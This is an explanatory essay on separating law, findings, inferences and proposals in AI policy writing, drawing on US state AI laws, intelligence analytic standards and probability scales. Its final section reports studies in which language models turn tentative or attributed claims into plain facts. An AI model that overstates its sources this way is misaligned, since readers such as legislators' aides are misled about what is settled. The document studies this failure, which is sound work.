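# Marking law, findings, inferences and proposals in policy writing by language models

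## What is the epistemic status of a claim, and why does policy writing need it marked?

Policy writing about artificial intelligence includes briefings for legislators, summaries of bills, compliance notes, think-tank reports and the news stories they draw on. These texts often contain claims that look alike but have different sources. "Developers must publish a safety framework" might come from a statute in force, a statute that takes effect next year, a bill, or one executive's essay. The *epistemic status* of a claim is what kind of claim it is, what it is based on, and how confident its author is entitled to be. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now draft, summarise and research such texts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates all or part of about 9% of published US news articles.

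Most claims in policy writing fall into one of four types: established law, empirical finding, the writer's inference, and proposal. The type matters because it determines what a reader should do next. Under New York's new AI law, a large developer that fails to file a disclosure statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, so its compliance officer needs to know when the duty begins. The officer can ignore a proposal or write to Congress about it. Claims of different types also go out of date in different ways. Legislatures amend statutes, later studies overturn findings, and a proposal may become law or be dropped.

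### What would settle each type

A writer can settle a claim of **established law** with the official text and a date. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shows why both are needed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). That version was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, so a writer relying on it would have expected a start in mid-March 2026. An amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, then repealed and replaced the Act's main article and moved the start to January 1, 2027.

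A bill's text cannot show that it was enacted, though. The evidence for that is Hochul's signature on March 27, 2026, recorded in a law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the official code page, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The code page ends with the words "Effective January 1, 2027", so as of December 5, 2026, the Act is enacted but not yet in effect.

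Journalists get this wrong too. On November 11, Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the Act "takes effect", when the state had only opened a registration website. A week later, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) covered the same registration and gave the January date correctly. California's counterpart, SB 53, has a simpler history. The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) announced the signature on September 29, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

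For an **empirical finding**, the reader needs to know the study and its design. *What do people want to fact-check?* (Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues, 2026) examined which statements people bring to an AI fact-checker when they may bring anything. The study recruited 1,025 people through Prolific, an online panel of paid participants, and kept the 457 who passed an attention check. A language model then labelled the 2,473 claims they had submitted. Only 2.3% concerned a policy, meaning a law, a regulation or a formal government programme. The model classed 21.4% as impossible to settle by evidence, a class that includes moral judgments, speculative predictions and subjective evaluations. The abstract rounds this to "roughly one in four", although 21.4% is nearer one in five, and a brief that copies the abstract will repeat the rounding. A reader given only the percentages would also miss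 two limits of the design: the participants were English-speaking Prolific users, and the labels came from a single model without human annotators to check them.

Marking a claim as a **proposal** requires saying who proposes what to whom. In 2026, at least three proposals for federal legislation on frontier AI (the most capable models) were in circulation, and they are easy to confuse.

- The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a bill with a number and sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin put it forward on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
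- The AI developer Anthropic circulated a discussion draft of a bill to lawmakers, which the news outlet *Politico* published in October.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on November 30 with what Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation".

The outline has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside testers with access like an employee's), speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better successors), and pacing the frontier. It is addressed to Congress, as the headline of Terry (2026), *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, shows. "Anthropic's proposed legislation" could mean the October draft or the November essay, so a careful writer would name the one intended.

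An **inference** is only as sound as its premises and reasoning, and a reader can't confirm it by checking a single document. When Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the October draft "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a reader checking that judgment has to compare the two texts and find out what Hashim counts as strength, because two people could agree on what every clause says and still disagree about whether the draft is much weaker.

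### One paragraph, unmarked and marked

Here is a short paragraph of the kind that appears in many briefings, with nothing marked.

> The largest AI developers in the United States face a growing set of rules. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also accept embedded evaluators and limit how fast their AI improves itself. The public rarely checks claims about policy, so publication alone will not keep developers honest.

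It reads smoothly, and a reader would come away believing in several duties that do not exist. The marked version has the same matter.

> A California law in force since January 1, 2026 requires frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York has enacted a law, effective January 1, 2027, that will require a similar framework from developers of that size and will require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed to Congress that federal legislation provide for embedded evaluators and for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One study, which used machine-made labels, found that 2.3% of the 2,473 claims that 457 people submitted to an AI fact-checker concerned a policy. From that finding and the two statutes, I infer that publication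 alone will probably not keep developers honest, because few members of the public will check what developers publish.

The second version is more than twice as long, a real drawback in a two-page brief, but it lets the reader see that the closing inference is rather weak. The unmarked paragraph made that inference sound as certain as the statute. A claim about whether a company follows its own safety plan might well count as a claim about an organisation, a category that made up 7.5% of the submissions, rather than a policy. The public is also not the only check. According to Public.Law's copy of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's Attorney General will have a similar power.

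### Type, certainty and provenance

The labels above mostly show the type of claim. A label can also show how sure the writer is and the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from. Type, certainty and provenance vary independently.

| Claim in the paragraph | Type | How sure a writer can be | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's framework duty | Law in force | Very sure of the wording; a copy of the code from December 2025 cannot rule out later court orders | Copy of the state code |
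| New York's start date | Law not yet in effect | Very sure, unless the legislature amends it again | Official code page and amending bill |
| Evaluators and speed limits | Proposal | Certain that Amodei proposed them; the merits are a separate matter | Amodei's essay |
| The 2.3% share | Finding | Fairly sure for this sample, much less for the wider public | Research paper |
| Publication is not enough | Inference | Not very sure | The writer's own reasoning |

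A claim's type is separate from its certainty, so a claim of law can be less certain than an inference. The claim that the ninetieth day after December 19, 2025 fell in March 2026 is an inference that nobody will dispute, while a claim of law that rests on the Chip Dispatch story alone would be false. Epistemic markers such as "probably" therefore cannot replace a type label, because they show how sure the writer is but not whether the doubt concerns a statute, a sample or an argument. US intelligence analysts work under written standards that also distinguish how likely a judgment is to be true from how good its basis is.

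Naming the source of a claim doesn't show what type of claim it is either. In Amodei's essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which is a factual claim about a company. Amodei also judges that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which is an inference mixed with a value judgment, and proposes legislation. "According to Amodei" could introduce any of the three, so it doesn't distinguish them.

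Ghafouri and colleagues made a similar separation. Their model labelled each claim's form (descriptive, statistical, causal or normative) and, separately, how it could be verified. Enacted laws counted as directly verifiable, and claims that need expert interpretation or inference counted as indirectly verifiable. The two dimensions only partly overlapped. Normative claims are about what is right or what should happen. The model classed 63% of them as unverifiable and the rest, more than a third, as verifiable in principle. The scheme has no class for proposals, which is one reason a general-purpose fact-checking scheme does not transfer directly to governance drafting.

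### Hard cases

The boundary between law and inference is the hardest to draw. Quoting a statute is a claim of law, while saying what it means is an inference about law. California and New York both forbid any frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, but the civil penalty clause in each state's law names only *large* frontier developers. It is reasonable to read New York's Act as imposing no penalty on a smaller developer that misleads the public. A lawyer might reply that the New York State Senate's text gives a state office power to make rules under the Act and leaves duties under other laws unchanged. Until a court or the regulator settles the question, the brief should present the no-penalty interpretation as the writer's own.

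Even a comparison of wording can move from law to inference. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the California provision on frameworks, requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" nearly the same ten. Anyone can check the claim of law that the words differ, but the conclusion that New York therefore demands more is an inference, and quite possibly a correct one.

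Statutes also contain factual claims. The opening section of S. 8828 includes the claim that the major developers have already voluntarily adopted frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature enacted this sentence as law, but whether it is true is an empirical question, and the evidence would have to come from the developers' conduct. A writer who cites the Act as proof of industry practice treats an empirical claim as if the statute had established it.

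Forecasts are inferences, however confident the forecaster. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports an expectation that AI regulation will change once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Events will show whether that was right, but a reader in December 2026 can only weigh the reasons for it. A statement about the future can also be a claim of law. "New York's Act takes effect on January 1, 2027" is one, because the text fixes the date, whereas "Developers will comply by then" is a forecast.

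Finally, "Amodei has proposed speed limits" reports a proposal, while "Frontier AI needs speed limits" asserts what was proposed. Anyone can confirm the first claim by reading the essay, and it stays true even if Congress ignores the essay, but confirming it does nothing to support the second. A summary that drops "Amodei has proposed that" from "Amodei has proposed that developers must admit evaluators" turns a suggestion into a duty. A related fault is *certainty distortion*, in which a model's rewriting changes how sure a text sounds although the meaning should have stayed the same.

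### Some terms from machine learning

In *pretraining*, a developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as policy briefs with correct claim labels. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

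Marchal and colleagues note that models store a vast amount of information about the world in their parameters during pretraining. That information can go out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) could correctly describe New York's measure as pending in October 2025, and a model trained on nothing later might still describe it that way. *Retrieval* addresses this by fetching documents when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. It helps only to the extent that the documents are accurate, and a search in November 2026 could have returned the Chip Dispatch story as easily as the code page.

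*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence turn out true. If a well-calibrated writer or model is "80% sure" of each of a hundred claims, about eighty should be true. Calibration concerns only certainty, so a well-calibrated model could still word every proposal as if it were law.

*Inter-annotator agreement* measures how far people who label the same text independently choose the same label, corrected for chance. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, is

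κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. The correction matters most when one label dominates. In the fact-checking study 72.1% of claims were descriptive, 11.8% causal, 11.5% statistical and 4.5% normative. Two annotators who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 55% of claims, so an impressive-sounding 80% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.56.

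An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's output, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Marchal and colleagues point out that rubrics have let developers use reward-based training on tasks where no program can check the answer. Deciding whether a sentence is a finding or an inference is often such a task. A judge may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, so its grades need to be checked against human labels, and those labels are only as good as the annotators' agreement with one another.

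## How do intelligence analysts mark facts, judgments and confidence?

US intelligence agencies have written rules for separating what an analyst knows from what the analyst concludes, and for stating how confident the analyst is in those conclusions. A misread phrase about Yugoslavia in 1951 and a wrong assessment of Iraq's weapons in 2002 shaped these rules.

### From "serious possibility" to a written standard

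In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

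Kent's paper starts with a briefing officer who points at a map and makes three statements. The first, that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, is a fact that photographs show. The second, that the airfield is "almost certainly" military, is a judgment about something knowable, based on strong but circumstantial evidence. The third, that the country will probably lengthen the runway, is an estimate of a decision its government may not have made yet. Close equivalents in AI policy are the text of a bill, whether a developer is complying with its own safety framework, and whether Congress will pass the bill.

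Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, wanted fixed words for the estimates. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, then decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence or the reader. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had five bands, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5). They reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate and forbade writers to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility". Even this chart was hard to keep consistent. It puts "probably not" at about 30%, but in the note to readers below it, "unlikely", a listed synonym, means one chance in four.

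The agencies never adopted the chart. Kent called its opponents "poets". These colleagues thought that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and they wanted to keep phrases like "may well". Kent conceded their point that there are probably as many poets among readers, on whom the precision would be lost. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey from the same period that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

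Kent weighed the evidence behind his example statements but did not discuss "confidence" as something analysts should state alongside the odds. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in 2024, points out this omission and traces how confidence statements developed. Estimates in the early 2000s increasingly stated "confidence levels" without defining them. One was the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, whose flawed analysis preceded the 2003 war and a fruitless search for the weapons. That estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The Act requires reviewers to evaluate, among other things, whether intelligence products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments".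 ODNI implemented this requirement through Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 in 2007 and replaced the directive with a fuller version in January 2015.

The 2015 version of ICD 203 still appears to be the basic text. ODNI amended it in December 2022 to strengthen the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias, and in 2023 to require annual training. In July 2026, ICD 203 was still on ODNI's official list, and the Federation of American Scientists' online list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, gave its date as January 2, 2015. But the Federation's list omits the 2022 and 2023 amendments, so it could also have missed another small one.

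Congress has also been legislating on analytic standards. A law of December 18, 2025 has a section on annual training in them (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) explains that the matching section of an earlier bill would add instruction on avoiding political bias. The report is good evidence of what that bill would have done, but weaker evidence of what the enacted section does. A newer bill, the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on analytic standards for products that draw on all kinds of sources. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would put standards for objectivity, timeliness and tradecraft into statute if enacted. It was still a bill on August 5, 2026, the date of the Senate Intelligence Committee's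 *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

### The nine tradecraft standards

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of ICD 203, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of the sources, data and methods, including how old and how current the information is.
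2. Express and explain the uncertainty of major judgments, covering both likelihood and confidence.
3. Distinguish underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and judgments.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations and outcomes, above all where uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would do great harm.
5. Address what matters to the reader and what the analysis implies.
6. Argue clearly, with the main message first and significant contrary information acknowledged.
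7. Explain how a judgment differs from earlier published ones, or that it is consistent with them.
8. Make the most accurate judgment possible, without dodging hard calls to avoid being wrong.
9. Use charts, maps and tables where they convey a point better than words.

The third standard comes closest to the separation that policy writing needs. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts need not list every assumption, but they should state any that the argument depends on (a "linchpin") or that fills an important gap in the information, and explain what would happen to the judgment if the assumption proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are events that would change the judgment if detected.

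One example is the inference that publishing safety frameworks will probably not keep AI developers honest, because few members of the public will check them. The underlying information is the two state laws and Ghafouri and colleagues' figure of 2.3%. The conclusion also depends on at least two assumptions: that people bring to a fact-checker roughly what they would check on their own, and that public scrutiny matters more than scrutiny by journalists, rivals and attorneys general. The second is the linchpin, because if it is false, the conclusion fails even if the figure is accurate. A lawsuit by an attorney general over a published framework would be an indicator against it. Writing "I infer" marks the conclusion as reasoning, but the third standard also requires the writer to identify the weak point in that reasoning.

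ICD 203 lets writers choose how to separate facts from assumptions and judgments, and prescribes no tags or colours. Analysts do it with verbs ("we judge", "we assume") and by putting facts and judgments in separate sentences. This keeps the prose readable, but a careless edit that cuts "we judge" can make a judgment read as a fact.

### Likelihood and confidence

For likelihood, ODNI gives analysts two sets of words for the same seven bands.

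| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms. A product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the paired terms express the same probability. The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it excludes impossibility and certainty, as Kent had wanted.

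*Analytic confidence* in a judgment depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Two estimates can give the same likelihood with very different confidence. Suppose a regulator has fined the developer in 49 of 98 comparable cases. Using the standard updating formula, (fines + 1) / (cases + 2), an analyst who started with no view either way would put the chance of a fine in the next case at 50%. One more fine would raise the estimate only to 50.5%. If the regulator is new and has decided no cases, the formula also gives 50%, but a single fine raises the estimate to 67%. A reader deciding whether to act now or wait for more information needs to know whether the 50% is based on many cases or none.

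ICD 203 gives "high confidence" as an example of a confidence level but does not define the levels. Most agencies use the high, moderate and low levels established by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the national estimates. In the council's 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, high confidence generally meant that the information was of high quality or that the issue permitted a solid judgment. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credibly sourced and plausible but lacked enough corroboration, and low confidence meant that it was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

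The directive forbids a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. This made-up forecast breaks the rule:

> We assess with moderate confidence that the United States is likely to enact a law on frontier AI in 2027.

A reader might take "moderate confidence" as a second helping of doubt and mentally lower "likely" to a coin toss, or might ignore one of the two terms. The sentence also gives no reason for either. A version that complies is longer:

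> The United States will probably enact a law on frontier AI in 2027. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Two representatives have put forward a bill and the head of a leading developer has called for legislation, but we have no information on how party leaders would vote. We assume that the president would sign such a law, and we would judge enactment unlikely if a veto were likely.

The first sentence now states only the likelihood, and the second states only the confidence. The third gives the underlying information and the main gap, and the last two state the linchpin assumption and its consequence.

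Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences has not cleared up the confusion between them. According to the university paper that ODNI released, senior readers complained about products that mixed the two, and a deputy director ordered analysts to state them separately in 2013. The 2015 directive made this the general rule, but agencies were still rewriting their guidance in December 2018. They all gave most weight to the quality of sources, but only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Analysts also seemed to default to "moderate" confidence for most products, so the label probably gave readers little information.

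The paper's deeper objection is that likelihood and confidence draw on the same factors. An analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia". But saying "almost certainly" with low confidence is nonsensical, according to the paper, because evidence too weak to trust could hardly justify a likelihood of 95%. Likelihood and confidence are therefore distinct but not independent, and a drafter (human or machine) who fills in the two labels separately can produce nonsensical combinations. The paper sets out four options: better guidance on confidence levels, a more rigorous version of them, a replacement, or no change.

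### Grading the source apart from the information

The analyst's confidence depends partly on raw reports, which have their own grading system. Kent mentions a "letter-number device", with grades such as A-2 and C-3, as standard among military attachés. It is usually called the Admiralty code, after the British naval authority where it originated, and NATO forces use a version of it. The letter grades the source from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source whose reliability nobody can judge. The number grades the information as confirmed by other sources (1), probably true (2), possibly true (3), doubtful (4), improbable (5) or impossible to judge (6).

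Reliable sources sometimes pass on bad information, and unreliable ones are sometimes right. A trade newsletter with a solid record might get a B. If it reports that New York's AI law has taken effect, but the official code gives a date in January 2027, that report is a B5. An anonymous leak of a draft bill that two congressional offices then confirm is an F1. A single "trust score" would hide the difference between the rating of the source and the rating of the information in both cases.

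People find it hard to rate the source and the claim separately. In a 1968 study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most of the ratings paired matching grades, such as B with 2, as if the rater had formed one overall impression and recorded it twice. The number scale also mixes corroboration ("confirmed") with truth ("probably true", "improbable"). Ten websites that copy one mistaken press release could look like confirmation. For governance drafting, the habit of asking separately about the publisher and the claim is more useful than the 36 possible codes.

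### The British and climate-science scales

UK analysts use a "probability yardstick" maintained by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a government office that sets standards for their work. A "remote chance" is up to about 5%, "highly unlikely" is 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40% to just under 50%, "likely" or "probable" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more. The gaps between bands are deliberate. They discourage argument over whether a 21% chance belongs in one band or the next, but they also leave an analyst whose estimate is 37% without a term for it. Kent tried to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", but the yardstick gives this one a numerical range.

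The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, determines confidence differently. Its 2010 guidance for authors, by Mastrandrea and colleagues, bases confidence on evidence and agreement. Authors judge the evidence by its type, amount, quality and consistency, and summarise it as limited, medium or robust. They rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then report confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high, with robust evidence and high agreement giving the highest confidence. For combinations in between, the guidance leaves authors some freedom, so two teams could report different confidence for the same evidence and agreement.

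An IPCC sentence may state both likelihood and confidence, as in "it is likely that … (medium confidence)". ICD 203 forbids combining the two in one sentence. The IPCC's likelihood bands also nest inside one another, with "likely" meaning 66–100% and "very likely" 90–100%, so a very likely event is also likely. In the American and British scales, each word has a separate band.

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" | Highest term |
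|---|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | 20–40% | 63–87% | almost certain, 87–99% |
| ICD 203 | 20–45% | 55–80% | almost certain, 95–99% |
| UK yardstick | 25–35% | 55–75% | almost certain, 95% or more |
| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% | virtually certain, 99–100% |

A brief that quotes an IPCC finding, a British threat assessment and an American estimate may use "likely" in three different senses. A writer who makes the wording consistent without checking each source's scale changes the claims.

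The IPCC's method is attractive for AI governance because a brief usually rests on published studies rather than secret reports, so a reader can check how many there are and whether they agree. But assessing agreement requires a body of independent work, and a question about a statute that has not yet taken effect may have one study behind it, or none. In that case, a writer can honestly report only "limited evidence".

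### Do readers understand the scales?

Readers can misinterpret probability terms even when they have a glossary. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to assign probabilities to statements from the panel's 2007 report. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. They took "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely than the panel meant, even when they could consult its definitions. Readers came closer to the intended meanings when the sentence itself included the numbers. Budescu and colleagues repeated the exercise in 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014 and found the same results.

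Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran the corresponding test for ICD 203 with 924 people online. One group saw the percentages in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could click to open the full table, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a control group had no guide. Interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time with the bracketed numbers and 32% of the time in the control group. The clickable table and the hover text did not substantially improve the match, a result relevant to software that hides the meaning of a label behind an icon.

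Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers, and words with numbers among 1,202 participants. Both formats with numbers produced better agreement than words alone, and adding words to numbers brought no gain. This supports Kent's "mathematicians" more strongly than Kent did, and perhaps analysts could drop the words altogether.

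These experiments tested whether readers understood a likelihood word as the probability range the writer intended, usually in isolated sentences. They did not test whether the writer's estimate was right, or whether a legislator's aide makes a better decision after reading a whole brief. Still, printing the range beside a likelihood word has little downside. Researchers have since run comparable tests on language models, with the same probability words and with IPCC statements.

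### What governance writing would have to add

ICD 203 has no label for law. Its third standard would count a statute, a bill and a survey result all as underlying information, and the directive does not require analysts to mark which of them is legally binding. Likelihood words cannot fill this gap. A writer has no reason to say "New York's Act is very likely in force" when the code can be checked. They are appropriate for contested interpretations, such as "A court would probably read the Act as imposing no penalty on smaller developers that mislead the public." The writer can then add that confidence is low because no court has ruled.

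It has no label for proposals either, and this omission is deliberate. ODNI's *Objectivity*, an official page on the standards, states that the intelligence community "does not make policy recommendations", and ICD 203 forbids shaping an assessment to advocate a policy. An analyst could report that Amodei has proposed speed limits on self-improving AI, and could estimate what such limits would do, but would not recommend them. Think tanks often write briefs to recommend something, so their writers need a fourth label. They also need to state the values behind the recommendation, since evidence about speed limits cannot determine how much delay is worth how much safety. Treating such a value as a linchpin to be stated openly would be a reasonable extension of the third standard, though its drafters did not include this.

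Two of the less discussed standards also apply well to policy writing. The first standard includes how old information is and whether it is still current, which for a claim of law means the date of the text consulted. The seventh requires the writer to explain changes from earlier judgments, and a compliance note could likewise explain changes in legal status: "Our October note described this as a bill. The governor has since signed it."

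### The third standard and AI tools

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) asked what a generative AI tool would have to do for an analyst using it to comply with ICD 203, and examined the directive's third and fourth standards. McMahon, a US government analyst, was then at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research centre on international affairs.

When reporting underlying information, the tool must cite documents that the analyst can open, show which words come directly from them, and be able to state facts without characterising them. McMahon's example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through stop lights, went the wrong way up a one-way street and then pulled over. "The subject drove evasively" contains a conclusion. If the tool offers that conclusion, it must present it separately, with the facts behind it and a cited source on what counter-surveillance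 driving looks like. Its assumptions must be consistent across a project and change when new information arrives, for instance that someone else was driving. Similarly, a summary of California's law would add a conclusion if it called a requirement "strict" when the statute only requires a developer to describe its approach.

McMahon suggests that the user could prompt the tool to distinguish between information in the library, its own assumptions and its own judgments. The paper presents these distinctions as criteria for a future experiment and reports no results. Dividing the answer into three parts would not be enough, because a tool can print an "assumption" that played no part in producing its answer. McMahon touches on this problem by citing a US standards body's principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output.

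McMahon also proposed adding a paragraph to ICD 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The published directive contains no such paragraph. The government instead issued a separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, which FAS dates to January 17, 2025. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an entry on a list of research topics, poses the open question of how to verify that a language model meets ICD 203's standards. In June 2026 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, where Kent's paper first appeared, published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, which warns that analysts may give AI-generated assessments too much weight because they "sound authoritative".

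## Do models turn tentative or attributed claims into plain facts?

Language models often remove words such as "possibly" or "we judge" when they edit an analyst's writing. Researchers have measured this most carefully in science and medicine, and one small study measured it in documents about US technology law. Researchers have also found that some models add doubts that the source does not contain.

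### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how models distort certainty when they rewrite scientific and medical text. In one example, a radiologist's report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3, a small open model, kept every medical term in its paraphrase but stated the disease as the cause.

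Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For an original text x_o and a model's version x_M, the change is

δ = c(x_M) − c(x_o),

and certainty distortion is the share of pairs for which δ is not zero. It divides into an upward part (δ > 0) and a downward part (δ < 0). Nobody can read c(x) directly off a page, so Belem and colleagues estimated δ by comparison. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, saw the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which was the original, and chose on a five-point scale which one stated the main finding with more certainty. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

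They then checked the judge against people. On 240 pairs, agreement among 129 annotators was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated with the annotators' consensus at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the average single annotator. So the judge is at least as good as a typical person at a task on which people often disagree.

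Its verdict on any one sentence is therefore not very reliable, though averages over hundreds of sentences are more reliable. Random errors would also tend to raise the overall distortion rate, because even a slight perceived difference counts as distortion. They would not obviously favour one direction, so an imbalance between upward and downward shifts is better evidence than the overall rate.

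### How often certainty changes, and which way

The main experiment tested five models: GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 (8B) and Llama 3.3 (70B). Each model paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. It also paraphrased 800 sentences from radiology reports and simplified them for patients. Averaged over the four tasks, distortion rates ranged from 30.0% for GPT-5.4-nano to 49.4% for Llama. Rates were highest for news rewriting, reaching 75.3% for Gemini and nearly the same for Claude Haiku. Rates were lower on the two radiology tasks, between 12.5% and 38.3%.

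Belem and colleagues report that most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it, but the results varied by model and type of text. On the scientific sentences, three of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama were roughly balanced. On radiology, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often.

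Any one kind of sentence will show some imbalance between raised and lowered certainty, since a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. The researchers therefore compared equal numbers of tentative and confident originals. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50–75% of the tentative scientific sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20–50% of the confident ones.

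Human writers overstate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people overstate about 30% of the scientific findings they report in the media. Using their own judge, they found that certainty was distorted, in either direction, in 23.9% of human-written news versions of the same scientific sentences, compared with 44.3–75.3% of the models' versions. The comparison isn't controlled, because the journalists may have had the whole paper or an interview to draw on.

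It is not yet clear why models strengthen claims. The study found no meaningful correlation between a model's agreement with a claim and its tendency to strengthen it. Claude Haiku and Gemini picked up habits of science journalism, such as opening with "Scientists have" and using verbs like "discovered", so the models may have learned the style of each genre. Training that rewards decisive answers is another possible cause, but the study did not test it.

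### Whole documents and repeated rewriting

A policy brief usually condenses whole documents. When the same five models summarised 500 academic abstracts as if for a literature review, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source. That rate is lower than the sentence-level one, but the changes were far more lopsided, with increases in certainty 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. At that rate, a brief that reports twenty findings would misstate the certainty of three to five of them, mostly by making them sound more certain. These figures are provisional because nobody has yet checked the judge's document-level verdicts against those of human annotators.

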